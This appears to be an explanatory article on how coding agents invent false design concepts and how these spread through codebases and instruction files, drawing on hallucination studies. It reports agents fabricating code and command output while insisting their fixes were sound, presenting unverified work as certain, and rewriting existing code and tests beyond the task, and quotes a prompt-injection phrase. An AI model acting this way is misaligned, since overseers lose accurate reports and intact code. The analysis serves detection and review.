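# False technical concepts invented by coding agents: how they spread through AI-written codebases and how to catch them

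## What a false technical concept is, and where agents leave one in a codebase

A false technical concept is a named idea, guarantee, rule or component that a codebase relies on as real or valid, although it is false, does not apply there, or does not exist. "Codebase" here means a project's source code and the documents kept with it.

Programmers have always written some false statements into their projects. Coding agents are language models that read files, run commands and edit code in a loop with little human input. They make this problem larger because they write the explanations of a system as well as the system itself. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes a software product at OpenAI for which the company's agent Codex wrote all the application code, tests and documentation. After five months, the product had more than a million lines, according to the commentary *Harness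 Engineering*. A reviewer of such a project cannot assume that a person checked any given statement about its design before it was added.

### How an agent works, and what it reads

Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, the manual for one such agent, divides a task into three overlapping phases in which the agent gathers context, acts, and verifies the result. To fix failing tests, the agent might run the test suite, read the errors, find and read the relevant source files, edit them, and run the tests again. The output of each step is added to the context, which is all the text the model receives when it produces its next output, and the model uses that context to choose the next step.

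A session is one run of an agent. A user can reopen an old session, but a new one starts without the earlier conversation. Findings, doubts and assumptions from earlier sessions reach a new one only if someone wrote them down, and a reader can't tell from a confident sentence whether anyone checked it. The written record is everything in a project that later agents may read: code, comments, documentation, notes, plans, commit messages and instruction files.

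Some of that record is loaded into every session. Claude Code starts by reading the project's instruction file, usually CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md, and the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes (whichever comes first) of a notes file that the agent keeps for itself. It reads most of the rest only as needed. It opens source files and documents relevant to the task, can inspect the recent commit history, and loads instruction files in subdirectories when it reads files there.

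People write much of this material, but agents can write it too. Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project* says that the agent decides what to save in its own notes, which can include debugging insights and remarks on architecture. The guide also describes the `/init` command, which has the agent analyse the codebase and draft the instruction file. So a sentence from an agent's comment in one source file, loaded only by sessions that open that file, can end up in text that every session loads, without any person having written it.

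### A constructed example: the account-order guarantee

In this constructed example, an online shop puts payment events, such as charges and refunds, into a queue, a list of messages that one program fills and other programs empty. An agent assigned to write the refund handler states in its design note that the queue delivers each account's events in order, and calls this the "account-order guarantee". This would mean that a customer's charge always arrives before the refund, so the agent writes the handler without a check that the charge exists. In a comment above the handler, it cites the account-order guarantee as the reason.

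The queue gives no such guarantee when several workers read from it. One worker takes a customer's charge and waits two seconds for the card company to answer. Another takes the same customer's refund and finishes at once, so the shop processes the refund before the charge. The agent's test passes because it runs only one worker, which handles events in the order they arrive. Some real queue products can be configured to keep order within a group of messages, which is part of why the sentence reads like real documentation.

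### Four kinds, and what exposes each

False technical concepts differ in what it takes to find them out. The shop could contain all four kinds.

| Kind | Example in the shop | What exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| A component that does not exist | A call to a "lock account" method that the queue's library lacks | A compiler or the first run, provided that code really calls it |
| A real idea applied where it does not hold | Undoing a card charge by rolling back a database transaction, which has no effect at the card company | A test that reproduces the real conditions; otherwise a reader who knows them |
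| An invented rule or guarantee | The account-order guarantee | The queue's manual or a reader who knows the queue; a test only sometimes |
| A name with no definite meaning | A "settlement coherence layer" that nobody can define | Only a reader who asks what it does |

Nonexistent components are the best-studied kind of false concept and the easiest to catch. *Hallucination Inspector* (2026) divides them into phantom symbols, such as a class or constant that a library never contained, and methods called on an object that does not have them. *Delulu* (2026), a test set for code completion, covers invented methods, parameters, variables and imports, and matches each type to a recognisable runtime error. But runtime errors reveal only invented names that the code uses. In *Refusing the Impossible*, Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026) asked language models for code that relied on things that do not exist.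 In 18% of the fabricated answers, the model had written ordinary, working code and attached the fictional name to it in a comment, a function name or the explanation. Checking a package registry would not catch these. An invented name can also match something real, as when one model recommended a Python package for reading oscilloscope files and the package of that name was an unrelated machine-learning tool.

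A misapplied idea gets past the compiler because every part of it exists. A test that shares the mistaken assumption won't catch it either. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes testing as a check of a program against stated requirements under assumed conditions of use, and points out that even a formal proof establishes nothing outside those conditions. Its examples include a test whose stand-in for an outside service ignores the real service's limits on how often programs may call it. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) includes an incident in which an agent added a real Amazon library to code that ran on Cloudflare's servers without checking that it worked there, and the production system crashed.

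Invented guarantees and invented rules have to be checked in different ways. A guarantee concerns how a product or machine behaves, so its maker's documentation can settle whether the guarantee is true, and a measurement can sometimes refute it. The shop could run ten workers under load and watch for a refund that is processed before its charge. One such event disproves the account-order guarantee, but a run without one proves little, since the fault depends on timing. An invented rule concerns what the software's owners want. Krentsel and colleagues give the example of an agent that decides to silently drop duplicate refund requests. A test written for that rule would pass because the test assumes the rule is correct. Only someone with authority over the business's refund policy can say that the rule is false.

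An empty name can't be refuted because it makes no claim. The code in a folder called "settlement coherence" compiles and passes its tests. To check whether the name means anything, a reader can ask what would behave differently if it disappeared, or ask two people to define it and compare their answers. An empty name may also acquire whatever meaning the code happens to allow. In Dasu and colleagues' study, the user named a fictional indexing method that supposedly needed only constant memory, and one model asked for it redefined constant memory as a constant amount on top of the stored data.

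These types can overlap. If the agent had watched a single worker process events in order and generalised from that, the account-order guarantee would be a real property applied where it doesn't hold. It counts as an invented guarantee because the queue's makers never promised the ordering described in the note.

### Bugs, old truths and useful names

Plenty of wrong code contains no false concept. To separate a bug from a hallucination, the usual word for fabricated model output, Dasu and colleagues propose asking whether a flawless debugger could repair the program without replacing the libraries, algorithms and claims it rests on. A sorting routine with a wrong boundary is a bug, since the algorithm exists and the repair is small. An import of a module that never existed is a hallucination, since no debugging helps and the programmer has to replace it. In *A Systematic Literature Review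 of Code Hallucinations in LLMs*, Gao, Fan and colleagues (2025) say that hallucinations differ from bugs because the model generates them confidently but without foundation, though they concede that the two remain hard to tell apart. The debugger question is more useful to a reviewer, who cannot see from a file how confident the model was. In the shop, the missing check in the refund handler looks like a bug, and a programmer may well repair it as one. The design note would still contain the false sentence, and whoever writes the next handler may rely on it.

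Other statements were true when somebody wrote them. Krentsel and colleagues note that assumptions about the conditions of use go out of date as software, hardware and working practices change. In one of Al Hasan and Biswas's incidents, an agent relied on an eight-day-old document and tried to overwrite a working production environment with redundant code. An expired statement and an invented one look alike to the agent that reads them, but only the expired one ever had outside evidence, meaning support that does not derive from the agents' own earlier text, such as a vendor's manual, a measurement or a person who knows. The invented one lacked such evidence even at its first occurrence, the earliest commit or document in which it appears. We can therefore learn something from studies of outdated rules about how a false concept lasts, but very little about how it begins.

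A new name isn't evidence of a problem, because anyone who builds a part of a system that had no name has to call it something. Suppose the shop's programmers change the system so that all of an account's events go to the same worker, which finishes each event before starting the next. "Account-order guarantee" would then be a good name for a property that the code provides and a test can exercise. The agent used the same words, so distrusting unfamiliar terms is a poor way to catch false concepts, and a reviewer has to ask what makes the statement true.

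### Where the four kinds fall in published taxonomies

Most taxonomies of code hallucination sort errors by what the output conflicts with. Gao and colleagues, who reviewed 60 papers, use three categories: factuality (the model is wrong about a library or language), faithfulness (the code departs from the task) and compatibility (the code fails in its environment). *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates* (2026) summarises older schemes, which group errors into conflicts with requirements, facts and project context. Nonexistent components fall under factuality or compatibility, and many misapplied ideas fall under compatibility. Invented rules fit badly because faithfulness mostly covers requirements that the code breaks, and an invented rule is a requirement that nobody set.

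These definitions also assume the context is correct. *An Empirical Analysis of Static Analysis Methods for Detection and Mitigation* (2026) treats existing libraries, their interfaces and whatever context the user provides as the "facts of the world". That works for a single request, but in a codebase the context may include an earlier agent's design note that states the account-order guarantee. Code that relies on the guarantee then agrees with the "facts".

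*Tracing Hallucinations in LLM Reasoning for UML Class Diagram Generation* (2026) describes the closest match to invented design concepts. It examined the reasoning that models wrote while turning requirements into class diagrams, which show a program's main parts and how they relate. Its categories for reasoning that the requirements do not support include Unsupported Entity, Unsupported Relation and Over-specific Detail. An agent that invents a component while planning makes much the same mistake. The study does not cover what happens to an unsupported entity once later code depends on it.

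Research has concentrated on errors that a machine can score. *Delulu* deliberately leaves out several other types, because judging them requires a project's own tests, human raters or a way to decide whether two pieces of code mean the same thing. Dasu and colleagues covered a wider range. They gave 270 impossible requests and 91 solvable ones to 17 models with openly published weights, and sorted the fabricated answers by the earliest tool that would catch them. In 47% of the fabrications, the code installed, imported or called something that does not exist. In another 43%, the code could compile and run, and the only thing wrong was a claim in a comment, a name or the surrounding prose. In one fabrication, a model invented a quotation from Intel's processor manual and built a data structure that relied on what the quotation promised. The mix depends largely on which impossible things the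 researchers chose to ask for, so the 43% is not an estimate of how common such claims are in real projects, but it does show that there is a large class of fabrications a compiler cannot catch.

Al Hasan and Biswas studied failures from actual use instead of test questions. They confirmed 547 failures among 16,586 reports that users of coding tools had filed on GitHub. They then sorted those failures, along with findings from 185 papers, into 33 types. Only one of the 547 involved an invented package, although six of the papers discuss that failure. Fifty involved False Assurance, in which the agent presents unverified work in an authoritative tone.

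Two of their subtypes resemble false technical concepts but differ from them. Misleading Documentation means an explanation that describes behaviour fundamentally different from what the code does. The comment on the shop's refund handler wouldn't qualify, because it correctly describes the handler as relying on ordered events, though it doesn't match how the queue behaves. Unwarranted Abstraction means needless design added to a trivial task, but a needless layer may still exist and work as its name implies. The larger categories that contain these subtypes account for 34 and 25 incidents respectively. These counts include only failures that users noticed and reported, so they can't include a false guarantee that everyone still believes.

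Another scheme, from Lin, Ning and colleagues (2025) in *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations*, sorts an agent's errors by the stage where they occur, which can be reasoning, execution, perception, memory or communication. They observe that errors can accumulate from step to step. The account-order guarantee would change category as it moved from a plan to stored notes to a message between agents. None of these studies follows an invented design concept through the life of a codebase, so their figures are evidence of how models fabricate, and only by analogy of how a fabrication becomes established.

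### Circular reporting

Journalists and intelligence analysts call a similar pattern circular reporting, in which a claim seems to come from several independent sources but all of them trace back to one. For example, a newspaper prints an unsourced detail, an encyclopedia cites the newspaper, and another newspaper cites the encyclopedia.

In the shop's project, the account-order guarantee first appears in the design note, and the comment above the handler repeats it. A later session reads the comment and writes a second handler on the same assumption. Another session adds the guarantee to the architecture document, and then somebody runs the command that drafts the instruction file, which repeats it too. An agent that now searches the project for the phrase finds it in five places, all derived from one unsupported sentence. Passing tests make the guarantee seem better supported, though they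 ran with only one worker. Krentsel and colleagues argue similarly that adding automated reviewers who work from the same documents brings no new evidence about the world, because they judge the code against the same premises.

The number of files that repeat a claim, such as that a queue keeps events in order, has no bearing on whether the claim is true. If the project uses version control, its history usually shows which commit introduced the phrase, so a reviewer can find the first occurrence and look for outside evidence there.

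## How coding agents come to invent a concept

No published study appears to have collected the first occurrences of false design concepts and sorted them by cause. The evidence is a few well-described cases, one count of word use, and experiments on related errors, such as calls to missing files and wrong diagnoses of bugs. It suggests that an agent may invent a concept to fill a gap in what it has read. Technical vocabulary may also lead it to a design the project doesn't need, or it may name something it has never defined with a word it often uses.

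### Filling a gap: the class that did not exist

Surge AI, a company that sells training data and evaluations to AI developers, tested three 2025 models on SWE-bench, a benchmark built from real bug reports in open-source projects. The models' only tool was a command line. Professional programmers then reviewed the failed runs. In one task, astropy, a Python library for astronomers, did not apply the user's number formats when it wrote a table as a web page. The correct fix adds two lines.

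Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro found the right file and printed it. The file was too long for the terminal, which showed only the beginning and the end, with a warning that a large part was missing. The missing part included the names of the class and method that needed repair. Gemini wrote that it had reviewed the file and that the class inherited from `BaseWriter`, which it had invented. It correctly named the class and method that needed repair, probably because astropy was in its training data.

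Over the next few turns, Gemini gave the invented class a method that supposedly handled number formats. It then wrote out the method's code as though quoting a second file, which it had also tried to read but whose relevant parts the terminal had cut out. The invented code called `get_str_vals`, a real method that didn't take those arguments or do what Gemini described. Gemini worked out a diagnosis and a fix from this. According to Surge AI, the only line of the proposal that came from text Gemini had read was the line it proposed replacing.

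Gemini needed a line number to make the change, so it wrote shell commands in its reasoning, without running them, and made up the terminal output. The made-up output variously placed the line at 365, 364 and 362, but it was actually at 440. When real error messages appeared, Gemini adjusted its account just enough to explain each one. After a Python error showed that `get_str_vals` did not accept the argument, Gemini considered whether other code had replaced the method at runtime. It blamed later errors on its editing commands and kept repeating that the logic of the fix was sound. It gave up after 39 turns and 693 modified lines without fixing the bug.

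Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 also assumed inheritance that did not exist. When the program crashed, it went back to the source code, found its mistake and reached the right fix. OpenAI's GPT-5 noticed that the output was incomplete, read the missing part, and solved the task on its first attempt. This is one task, picked because the contrast was striking, so it can't be used to rank the three models. Still, Sonnet 4's wrong guess did little harm once the model went back and checked it.

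A reviewer following the Gemini session could have noticed that the agent made a claim about a file right after a warning that most of the file was missing. The log of executed commands would have shown that no command produced the terminal output the agent made up. In a finished change, the equivalent sign is a statement about existing code that doesn't cite a file and line. A text search for `BaseWriter` would have shown within seconds whether it existed in the codebase.

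Smaller guesses of the same sort are common in later data. *StateMirror* (Shan, Huo et al., 2026) examined 4,398 runs of a coding agent and confirmed 9,595 actions that rested on a false assumption about the agent's surroundings. One action imported `env` from a module that provided only `Env`. At least one such action occurred in 32.3% of the successful runs and 46.6% of the failed ones. More than 85% of the actions concerned files, folders, Python modules or the names inside them, which a program can look up.

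A wrong explanation of why a program fails is closer to a false design concept, because the agent bases its solution on that explanation. *Better Understanding, Better Fixes?* (Cai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on repairing 832 bugs in Java programs. Each model also had to show some of its understanding, for instance by picking out the existing tests that expose the bug or by predicting which lines would run. The models picked exactly the right tests for only 23.0% to 40.9% of the bugs. Of 812 repairs inspected by hand, 590 were judged hallucinated, and in 45.9% of those the model had changed code that did not cause the failure.

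That study counts any repair that departs from what the developers intended, so many of the 590 would count as ordinary bugs under Dasu and colleagues' debugger question. A few look like `BaseWriter` on a small scale. In one, the developers had fixed the bug with a new variable, `removeGlobals`, and the model's repair relied on `removeGlobal`, which nobody had defined. The models had no tools and saw only the faulty functions and, in most experiments, some tests. The results therefore show what a model writes when information is missing, and an agent that can search the whole project should do better.

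Agents also make up details in conversation. *MIRAGE-Bench* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that had to ask a colleague for permission to delete some code repositories. When the colleague asked something the task had not covered, the agent made up an estimate of "1-2 weeks". If the agent had put such an answer into a project plan, later readers would have taken it for a decision.

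### Why a guess sounds certain

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares language models to students taking an exam that gives no marks for a blank answer. It explains hallucination in two parts, one for each stage of training.

In the first stage, a model learns to predict text from a very large collection of it. The model can learn spelling and grammar because they follow patterns, but it can't work out a person's birthday that way. If it hasn't seen the birthday, it can only produce a plausible date. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (*Nature*, 2026) proves that a model's rate of false output is at least about twice the rate at which it would misjudge whether a given statement is valid. It also shows, in a simplified setting, that a model invents arbitrary facts at a rate at least roughly equal to the share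 of those facts that appear exactly once in the training text. If a fifth of all birthdays appear exactly once, the model should invent at least about a fifth of the birthdays it gives. This holds even if the training text contains no errors.

The design of a private codebase is an extreme case because its details may never appear in the training text. Unlike a model asked for a birthday, an agent can read the details it needs. For anything it hasn't read, it can rely only on the pattern of similar projects, where a writer class often inherits from a base class and a queue sometimes keeps events in order. The theorem does not cover agents with access to files, so this is an extension of its argument, not a proven result.

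Later training could teach a model to admit ignorance, but the usual tests discourage it. Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability *p* of being right earns *p* points on average and admitting ignorance earns none, so guessing scores higher on average however small *p* is. A 2025 review of ten popular benchmarks found that nine graded this way, including SWE-bench. On SWE-bench, an agent that stops and reports that it could not see the middle of a file gets the same score as one that leaves 693 damaged lines behind.

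They propose penalising errors and stating the penalty in the question. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points, a guess with probability *p* of being right earns *p* − (1 − *p*)*t*/(1 − *t*) on average, which is above zero only when *p* is greater than *t*. With a penalty of three points, guessing raises the expected score only when the model is more than 75% confident. They also show why developers have had little reason to adopt cautious methods. When four models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, answered each question twice and declined if the two answers disagreed, every model made fewer errors but also got a lower accuracy score.

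The same incentives tend to make bluffs specific, because "September 30" can earn the point when "some time in autumn" cannot. Training adds to this effect. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), people who rate answers during training often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, and the model learns to supply what they prefer. When Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots what "PGGB" stands for, each gave a different wrong expansion, and none asked where the abbreviation came from. A coding agent that finds an unexplained abbreviation in a source file is in much the same position.

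Krentsel and colleagues distinguish invention from reward hacking, in which an agent exploits a flaw in how its work is scored. They argue that nothing rewards an agent for calling an interface that does not exist. This is true within a single task, but training as a whole can still reward guessing, because some guesses are right.

Models can learn to decline when they don't know an answer, and some now do so most of the time. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual knowledge that includes software engineering, measures how often a model that fails to answer a question correctly gives a wrong answer instead of declining or answering in part. In autumn 2026 the lowest rate was 4%, for Gemini 4 Argon. But a direct question prompts a model to consider whether it knows the answer, and nobody asked the agent in the online shop whether the queue kept events in order. The agent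 wrote the account-order guarantee in passing, as a reason for something else. A good score on direct questions doesn't show that a model will notice such a claim.

### Why the next statement agrees with the first

A language model chooses each token, a small piece of text, based on everything already in its context. Once Gemini had written that the class inherited from `BaseWriter`, that sentence was in the context along with the real contents of the files. Describing `BaseWriter`'s methods was then a more natural continuation than saying that `BaseWriter` didn't exist. Surge AI recommends distinguishing what a model has seen, what it remembers from training and what it has guessed, but all three appear in the context simply as text unless the model labels them.

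*How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press et al., 2023) documented this effect, which it calls hallucination snowballing, in an earlier generation of models. ChatGPT and GPT-4 would give a wrong answer and then justify it with false claims. When asked about their mistakes separately, ChatGPT identified 67% of them and GPT-4 identified 87%. Missing knowledge therefore does not fully explain the mistakes, and the models were also producing reasons to fit an answer they had already given.

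*Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) measured the effect in newer models that wrote long factual answers. In the smallest model of one family, a claim was 1.08 times as likely to be unsupported when it followed an unsupported claim as when it followed a supported one. In a model about 13 times larger, it was 1.71 times as likely. The comparison used only answers that contained both supported and unsupported claims, so that hard topics could not explain the difference.

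The title overstates the case against large models. After a supported claim, the smallest model's next claim was unsupported 74% of the time, compared with 29% for the larger model. Multiplying these rates by the figures above gives roughly 80% and 50% after an unsupported claim. The larger model was more accurate in both situations, but its rate of unsupported claims rose more after it had made one.

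The paper also explains why the model gives little sign of trouble afterwards. Chakrabarti compared each model with a stronger one. For every candidate next token *x*, let δ be the logarithm of the probability the model gives to *x*, minus the logarithm of the probability the stronger model gives it. The average of δ², taken over the model's own predictions, splits exactly into two parts:

average of δ² = (average of δ)² + variance of δ

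The first part reflects how far the two models disagree on average. The second reflects how unevenly the disagreement is spread over the candidates, and it is large when the model gives high probability to a few candidates that the stronger model rates as unlikely. The model's own uncertainty affects only the first part. When a model began a false claim, its uncertainty and both kinds of disagreement rose together. Its uncertainty then fell by half in less than one token, while the disagreement took three to five tokens to do the same, so for a few tokens the model was confident again but still likely to go wrong.

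To test whether the uneven disagreement causes later errors, Chakrabarti reduced the unevenness during generation while keeping the average disagreement fixed. Unsupported claims in the rest of the answer fell by 35% to 74% across six models. He also tested a standard detector that samples several answers and checks whether they differ in meaning. Its signal was 28% to 34% weaker on the follow-up falsehoods than on the first one. All these models have open weights and at most 32 billion parameters, and they wrote prose about facts, not code. If coding agents behave similarly, asking an agent how sure it is will reveal more when it first mentions a concept than after it has written ten paragraphs that build on it. The earlier guess won't influence a new session unless the agent saved it in a file.

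### Following the vocabulary: the Greenhouse ticket

An agent can also make mistakes with real concepts. Jochen Lillich, a former operations engineer, describes an example in Monospace Mentor's *AI can be a great help in doing the wrong thing well* (2026). An agent writes most of the code for his side project, Greenhouse, an interactive website connected to the streaming service Twitch. In August 2026, after the Twitch connection was finished, the agent suggested a follow-up task to make the connection more resilient.

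The ticket proposed a "durable subscription ownership record", a "safe cleanup tombstone" and "independent EventSub operation fencing". EventSub is Twitch's service for notifying other programs of events. A tombstone is a marker left in place of deleted data so that a late message does not restore it. Fencing blocks changes from a program that no longer has permission to make them. Engineers use both when many machines share the same data. Lillich writes that he did not understand a word of the ticket but approved it because he trusted that the model did.

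The first attempt took hours, and a separate agent reviewed it and concluded that it had too many flaws to save. Lillich then told the agent to break the task into smaller pieces and try again. A few hours later he had a large amount of new code, with tests, that seemed to cover every situation the website and Twitch could get into. One part handled the case in which Twitch had issued an access token but Greenhouse had failed to store it. He waited until then to ask for a review of whether the code was useful enough to justify maintaining it. The answer was an emphatic no, and he had lost a day's work.

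Lillich calls the instruction to use smaller pieces a big mistake. It removed the difficulty that had stopped the first attempt, as intended, but it did not address whether Greenhouse needed any of this. Each piece could be correct by the standard of the ticket. But the ticket, like an invented rule, set a requirement that nobody had asked for, and passing tests could not show that the requirement made sense.

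When Lillich asked the agent where it had gone wrong, it replied that its own distributed-systems language had led it towards optimisations far beyond what the site needed. It also said it had known that Greenhouse was not safety-critical but had not let this limit the design. The explanation is plausible, since text about tombstones and fencing usually comes from systems that need them, and a model with such text in its context will tend to produce more text like it. But nobody tested the explanation by giving an agent the same task in plain words to see whether it would build something smaller. The agent generated its explanation afterwards, in reply to a question that assumed something had gone wrong, so it is not a record of what caused the earlier output. A simpler possibility is that the agent did as it was told, since the ticket specified elaborate protection and Lillich approved it.

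Whatever the cause, a warning sign was visible before anyone wrote code. The goal that Lillich quotes lists several mechanisms but no failure that a Greenhouse user had encountered or would notice. A reviewer can spot that omission without knowing what a tombstone is.

### Reaching for a favourite word

Agents also favor everyday words that, unlike "tombstone" and "fencing", have no agreed meaning in software. Hillel Wayne, a programmer and writer, noticed that all the AI-generated specifications he had worked on contained the word "spine". For *The LLMs yearn for the spines* (Wayne, 2026), he used GitHub's search to count public pull requests (proposed changes submitted for review) with "spine" in the title. He found fewer than a thousand in 2020 and more than 17,000 between January and the start of September 2026. The 2026 figure was about 20 times the total for all of 2025, while the number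 of all public pull requests grew by only about half. Titles containing "seam" also increased about twentyfold, those with "lane" thirtyfold and those with "ladder" tenfold.

Wayne counted pull request titles because the longer descriptions can mislead. In 2022, more than 30,000 pull requests mentioned a "ladder", but nearly all of those he sampled were automatic updates of one Amazon library whose release notes contained the word. A single busy project could still inflate the title count, which Wayne acknowledges but does not pursue. He did not sort the pull requests by author, although in a spot check many named Claude or the coding tool Cursor as co-author. He also could not tie the rise to one model, because it began before the releases that might have explained it.

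The count is good evidence that agents have spread the term "spine". It is weaker evidence of how often agents coin the term independently, since a project that names one module "spine" may repeat the name in the title of every later change to that module. The count also doesn't show that any of these projects contains a false concept, since "spine" may name something real in the code.

A favourite word becomes risky when an agent uses it before giving it a meaning. Suppose that an agent in the shop titles a change "Add the refund spine" but adds only a folder of loosely related functions. A later agent reads the title, takes a spine to be something that holds steps in sequence, and writes code that relies on refunds following charges, which is the account-order guarantee again. A reviewer could notice the word "the" in the title, which implies that readers already know about the refund spine,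 although no file, comment or glossary defines it.

### What running the code corrects

Coding agents run the code they write, so they usually discover when a component they invented doesn't exist. Shan and colleagues followed 1,606 episodes in which an agent acted on a false assumption and received an error. In about 70% of them, the agent later repeated the action correctly, typically after three steps. In the other 30%, it never did, and the run continued for a median of 18 more steps before failing.

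Agents recover more reliably when the error identifies the false assumption. Shan and colleagues built a program that checks an agent's proposed action against the real files and modules before the action runs, and reports exactly what is missing. With that report, agents corrected 95% or more of the faulty actions. Gemini got no such report about `BaseWriter`, the invented class that misled it. The fix that Surge AI quotes does not call the class, which appeared only in Gemini's explanation of why the fix should work. Running the code could therefore produce errors about arguments and indentation, but not about `BaseWriter`.

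Wrong diagnoses are even harder to catch by running code. Of the 590 hallucinated repairs that Cai and colleagues found, 90 failed to compile, 65 of them because they named something that did not exist. An agent with a compiler would have noticed all 90, but about 16% of the 590 passed every test the developers had written. The models' own tests were also unreliable. Nine of the tests that the researchers examined failed on the faulty program and passed on the model's repair, as a good test should, but also failed on the developers' correct version. The model had made the same mistake in the test as in the repair, so the wrong repair appeared correct.

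An invented claim about design may never cause an error. The shop's single-worker test passes, and Greenhouse's new code came with tests for cases that did not matter. Running and fixing code therefore removes the inventions that cause errors and leaves the rest, often next to a passing test. Nobody has measured the mix of inventions that remains, but a reviewer who finds no missing classes in an agent's work has learned very little about whether the code's guarantees hold.

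## Which text later agents obey, and how to write instruction files

An invention that causes no error stays in the written record and does harm if a later agent acts on it. The likelihood of an agent doing so depends partly on where the invention is written. No published experiment appears to have put an invented guarantee in different places and compared the results. In the closest experiments, which used outdated coding conventions, agents followed a written rule in at least nine out of ten choices, even when the existing code did something else.

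### Instructions and tool output

Text reaches a model in messages with labelled roles. The agent's maker writes the system message, the person using the agent writes user messages, and tool messages contain the results of commands and file reads. Model developers train models to rank these roles and to follow a lower-ranked instruction only if it is compatible with everything above it. *IH-Benchmark* (2026) calls this ranking the instruction hierarchy and credits Wallace and colleagues with formalising it. *IH-Challenge* (2026), a training dataset, ranks the roles from highest to lowest as system, developer (the company building a product on the model), user and tool.

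The ranking protects against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides a command such as "ignore your previous instructions" in a web page or file that an agent will read. But an agent also reads the project's own code through a tool, so the code gets the same low rank as the attacker's web page.

Xu and Wu (2026), in *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, describe how two widely used agents pass a project's text to the model. Claude Code puts CLAUDE.md in a user message directly after the system prompt and introduces its instructions with a warning that the model "MUST follow them exactly as written". OpenAI's Codex CLI puts AGENTS.md in a user message too and labels it as instructions, but without the warning. Both agents pass source files to the model as tool output. The model would therefore receive the online shop's account-order guarantee as an instruction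 if it were in the instruction file, but only as information if it were in the comment above the refund handler.

A small experiment suggests that project files do rank this high in practice. *Harness-IF* (Huang, Que and colleagues, 2026) gave nine models pairs of conflicting rules in different parts of an agent's instructions, and swapped the rules' positions so that neither had an advantage. Over 916 runs, project files tied for first place with system prompts and the user's request. Tool descriptions came next, then descriptions of skills, which are reusable instructions an agent loads for certain kinds of task. The experiment used only four pairs of rules, and only six of the nine models showed exactly this order, so the order is only a tendency.

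### When the document and the code disagree

In *The Working Set of a Coding Agent*, Mohammadi, Klein and colleagues (2026) showed that a written rule can completely override the example set by existing code. They built a project with ten engineering rules in a document called STYLE.md and existing modules that broke either four of the rules or all ten. For example, the document required programs to store money as whole cents, while the modules used floating-point division, which can introduce rounding errors. Agents then wrote a series of new functions for the project, and in all 39 trials they followed the document wherever the modules conflicted with it.

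A competent model might have used whole cents anyway, so the researchers also tested the reverse case, in which the document prescribed floating-point amounts, the worse practice, while the existing code used whole cents. The agents still followed the document.

A further comparison tested how a wrong document affects agents' choices. Agents chose the better form in 100% of decisions with a correct document, 33% with no document and only good code to imitate, and 0% with a document that prescribed the worse form. Deleting an outdated rule was therefore better than keeping it, but good examples in the code were not enough to teach agents a convention.

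Xu and Wu tested a remedy in October 2026. They wrote 40 small Python projects, each with working modules, a passing test suite, an instruction file and a request for a new feature. To build the feature, an agent had to make four or five choices between two conventions, such as `print` or `logging` for status messages. The existing code always used one convention and the instruction file prescribed the other. For each of the 16 kinds of choice, the convention used in the code in some projects was the one prescribed by the instruction file in others, so a model's own preferences could not explain the totals.

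The remedy was one sentence in the user-level instruction file, which an agent loads in all of the user's projects. The sentence tells the agent to "follow the conventions used in the existing code" when documentation and code disagree, and to list each inconsistency in its final reply. Claude Code (running Claude Sonnet 5.5) and Codex CLI (running GPT-6 Sol) attempted each project twice with the sentence and twice without it, for 320 runs in total.

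| Result | Without the sentence | With the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Choices that followed the code, both agents | 4.2% | 91.4% |
| Claude Code's choices that followed the code | 7.5% | 94.4% |
| Codex CLI's choices that followed the code | 0.8% | 88.3% |
| Claude Code runs that reported the conflict | 79 of 80 | 80 of 80 |
| Codex CLI runs that reported the conflict | 2 of 80 | 80 of 80 |
| Codex CLI runs that rewrote existing code | 20 of 80 | 0 of 80 |

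Without the sentence, 90.1% of choices followed the stale file, and the rest matched neither source. Claude Code usually noticed the conflict, but in the 79 runs where it mentioned it, 86.2% of its choices still followed the file. One reply listed four existing modules and said their conventions "go against CLAUDE.md", as if the working code were wrong.

Codex CLI rarely mentioned the conflict and sometimes did more damage. In the 20 runs where it rewrote existing code to match the file, it removed a median of 198 lines from nine files. Xu and Wu then restored the project's original tests, which failed in 17 of the 20 runs. In one run, the agent had replaced a data type called `Column` with plain text constants, so the original tests could no longer import it. A reviewer who runs only the tests an agent leaves behind could miss this damage, because the agent can rewrite the tests too.

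### Why the document prevails

Xu and Wu attribute their result to the instruction hierarchy. The agents noticed that the file conflicted with the code and followed it anyway, so they did not follow it out of ignorance of the code. The outcome reversed when the message containing the stale file also included a second instruction about which source to trust, although the file and its position stayed the same. Moving the stale text into an ordinary document that the agent would read through a tool would have tested the explanation directly, but Xu and Wu did not do this.

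Mohammadi and colleagues' experiment suggests that rank only partly determines which text agents obey. Agents do not load a file called STYLE.md automatically, so the model presumably read it through the same tool as the code, yet the agents followed it over the code every time. The tasks told the agents to reread STYLE.md, which may have given it the authority of the task, but Mohammadi and colleagues leave the cause open.

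The agents may also have made a reasonable guess. A team's written conventions are often ahead of its code, especially midway through a change of convention. An agent that sees only a file and some modules can't tell which is out of date. Xu and Wu made the file the outdated source in all 40 projects, so following the code was always right. Their results therefore can't show how the sentence could harm a team whose code is behind its documents.

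Under any of these explanations, agents can become more likely to obey a statement even if it stays outside the instruction file. If the shop's CLAUDE.md contains the line "Read the architecture document before changing a handler", agents may treat the account-order guarantee in that document much like an instruction.

Agents don't obey every instruction they receive. In the main part of Huang and colleagues' study, 12 models each complied with 72.1% to 85.9% of the rules that applied to their work. Every model did worse on rules that went against its usual behaviour, by 5.8 percentage points on average. Another AI model judged most of these results, and a different judge often disagreed with it, so the exact levels are uncertain. If the pattern holds for design claims, a model is less likely to obey an instruction that corrects a false concept when that concept fits its habits.

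### What comments do to the code that follows

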